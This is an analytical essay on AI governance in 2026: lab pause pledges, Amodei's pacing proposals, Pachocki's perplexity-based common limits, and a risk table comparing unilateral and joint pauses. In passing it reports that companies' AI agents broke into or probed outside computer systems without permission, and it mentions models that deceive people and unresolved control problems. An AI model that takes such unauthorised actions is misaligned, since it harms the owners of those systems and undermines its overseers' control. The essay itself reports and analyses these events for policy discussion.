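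In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that some people want the companies to keep their most capable models internal and give customers limited access through particular products. That would leave a few executives in charge of far better tools than anyone else has. Some employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, so the people who see the danger most clearly may lack the authority to stop a project.

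An AI company that stops work to wait for outside review gives its competitors time to catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a company that stopped work for a review of that length could lose most of its lead.

Mowshowitz says Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but not the full access that employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A company that expected AGI in 30 years would want to protect its secrets too, so this doesn't show that urgency is the cause of the limits.

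Anthropic is now trying a compulsory wait of its own. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company won't use it for research into making the next one more capable, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. An evaluator who needed 11 weeks would finish less than a fifth of the work in that time. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would be about long enough for such an evaluation.

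### The pause pledge and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The decision fits the theory that expecting AGI soon makes people hurry. A company has little reason to promise to stop if it thinks its rivals will keep going.

In July, many AI company employees petitioned the US government to control the pace of AI development, and one of the signatories was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Signing a petition is much easier than stopping work, but the signatories were asking for rules that would also slow their own employers.

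OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and paused training of its most capable models in September, while Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses came after the companies' AI agents had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission. They show that companies racing towards AGI can slow down, but they are weak evidence that expecting AGI causes restraint, because a visible accident would lead many companies to stop and investigate.

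### Amodei's essay of September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because of the security incidents and because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly through early recursive self-improvement. Shorter timelines had become a reason for Amodei to favour more restraint.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei noted that companies would need government help with parts of the second, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

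He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any sophisticated way, so researchers would have learned little about the dangers by studying them for longer. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning supports slowing down later in the race rather than earlier, though that is also when a company has most to lose by stopping.

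The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) named competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to acting on that agreement. Eleven weeks after the essay, there were still no new laws (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

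### Pachocki's common limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposes that companies slow down together by agreeing on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not crossing it until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores mean better predictions. A model that always gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

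Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and worries that safety research may not keep up. He also published OpenAI's perplexity figures, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. His willingness to reveal this makes the proposal more credible than a general call for caution.

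Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed something similar in *Coordinated pausing*. Under their scheme, a company whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work until adequate safeguards are in place. Pachocki's limit could apply before anyone discovered a particular danger, which matters if new abilities appear without warning.

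Choosing a fair limit would be difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second treats it as two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. The second model would seem closer to the limit even though it predicts the text no better. OpenAI staff replied that companies could easily adjust for this.

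Other problems are more serious. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and keep improving its models in other ways. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, added that companies would keep discovering better methods during a pause, so progress could jump when it ended. He would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models.

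The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), so a company could endorse the idea while expecting never to reach a limit that would stop it. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still thought perplexity was a much better measure than computing power alone, because much of companies' progress now comes from using computing power more efficiently.

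### The dispute over unreleased models

Two days after Pachocki's proposal, Mills reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about what to do with internal models that many of them considered unsafe to release. Some thought researchers could solve the control problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

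Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is an important objection to treating a delayed release as a pause. If a company uses an unreleased model to build its successor, research continues at full speed even though customers see no new product. Business Today's *Stop training new models* also mentions researchers' warnings that testing and using such models internally is risky.

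The report shows that people with access to the same models can want different things, though it can't show how many want each.

### What happened next

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if security and alignment hadn't improved enough. He said no safety incident had caused it. The delay is therefore better evidence than the earlier pauses that someone who expects rapid progress may choose to slow down.

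Anthropic's six-week delay equals nearly half of a three-month lead, and if rivals' research is now moving twice as fast as before, they can do what used to be 12 weeks of work in that time. But UA.News reports that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also announced the delay 11 days after a share sale raised $81.3 billion, when it had less immediate need to impress investors. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, so outsiders can't count on Anthropic to repeat them.

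Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Amodei went further by asking for laws that could block training or releases. He still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to expect Anthropic to notice if that became true.

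David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accused Amodei of seeking rules that large companies could afford and start-ups couldn't. Amodei wants the rules to cover only frontier companies, which weakens this objection, but a start-up trying to catch up would eventually face the same costs. His proposals could help safety and also benefit Anthropic commercially.

After meeting with the White House on 3 December, the companies in the voluntary accord also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will aim to have an independent board committee at each company review its compliance by that same January date.

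### When the same belief leads to restraint

In 2026, expecting AGI soon may make a company's leaders want to slow down rather than hurry, but they may still keep going because they expect their rivals to. The following example, which shows how much the rivals matter, assumes that there are only two companies and that only the first to finish can cause a catastrophe.

| What happens | Chance that our company finishes first | Risk if we do | Risk if the rival does | Total risk |
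|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 60% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| We pause and lose a little ground | 50% | 6% | 20% | 13% |
| We pause and lose a lot of ground | 40% | 6% | 20% | 14.4% |
| Both pause | 60% | 6% | 12% | 8.4% |

A company that pauses alone helps slightly if it keeps most of its lead and makes things worse if it doesn't, while companies pausing together help far more. Leaders who believe this could keep racing while sincerely asking the government to slow everyone down. They could also be using the government's inaction as an excuse, so it matters whether they accept a short pause that wouldn't set them back much.

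The example also depends on researchers being able to use the pause to lower the company's own risk. If they had nothing useful to study, that risk would stay at 10% and a pause would only help the rival. Amodei's change of mind since 2023 follows this logic.

Security incidents can also weaken the case for racing by undermining a company's argument that it should win because it is much safer than its rivals. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack by OpenAI's agents had happened to it. If the companies are about equally dangerous, a company never lowers the risk by building rather than abstaining, even if its rival is certain to succeed.

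Anthropic's decision in January will be a harder test than its announcement in November. If its safeguards still fall short while rivals keep training, the company will have to either extend the delay or decide that the safeguards are good enough.
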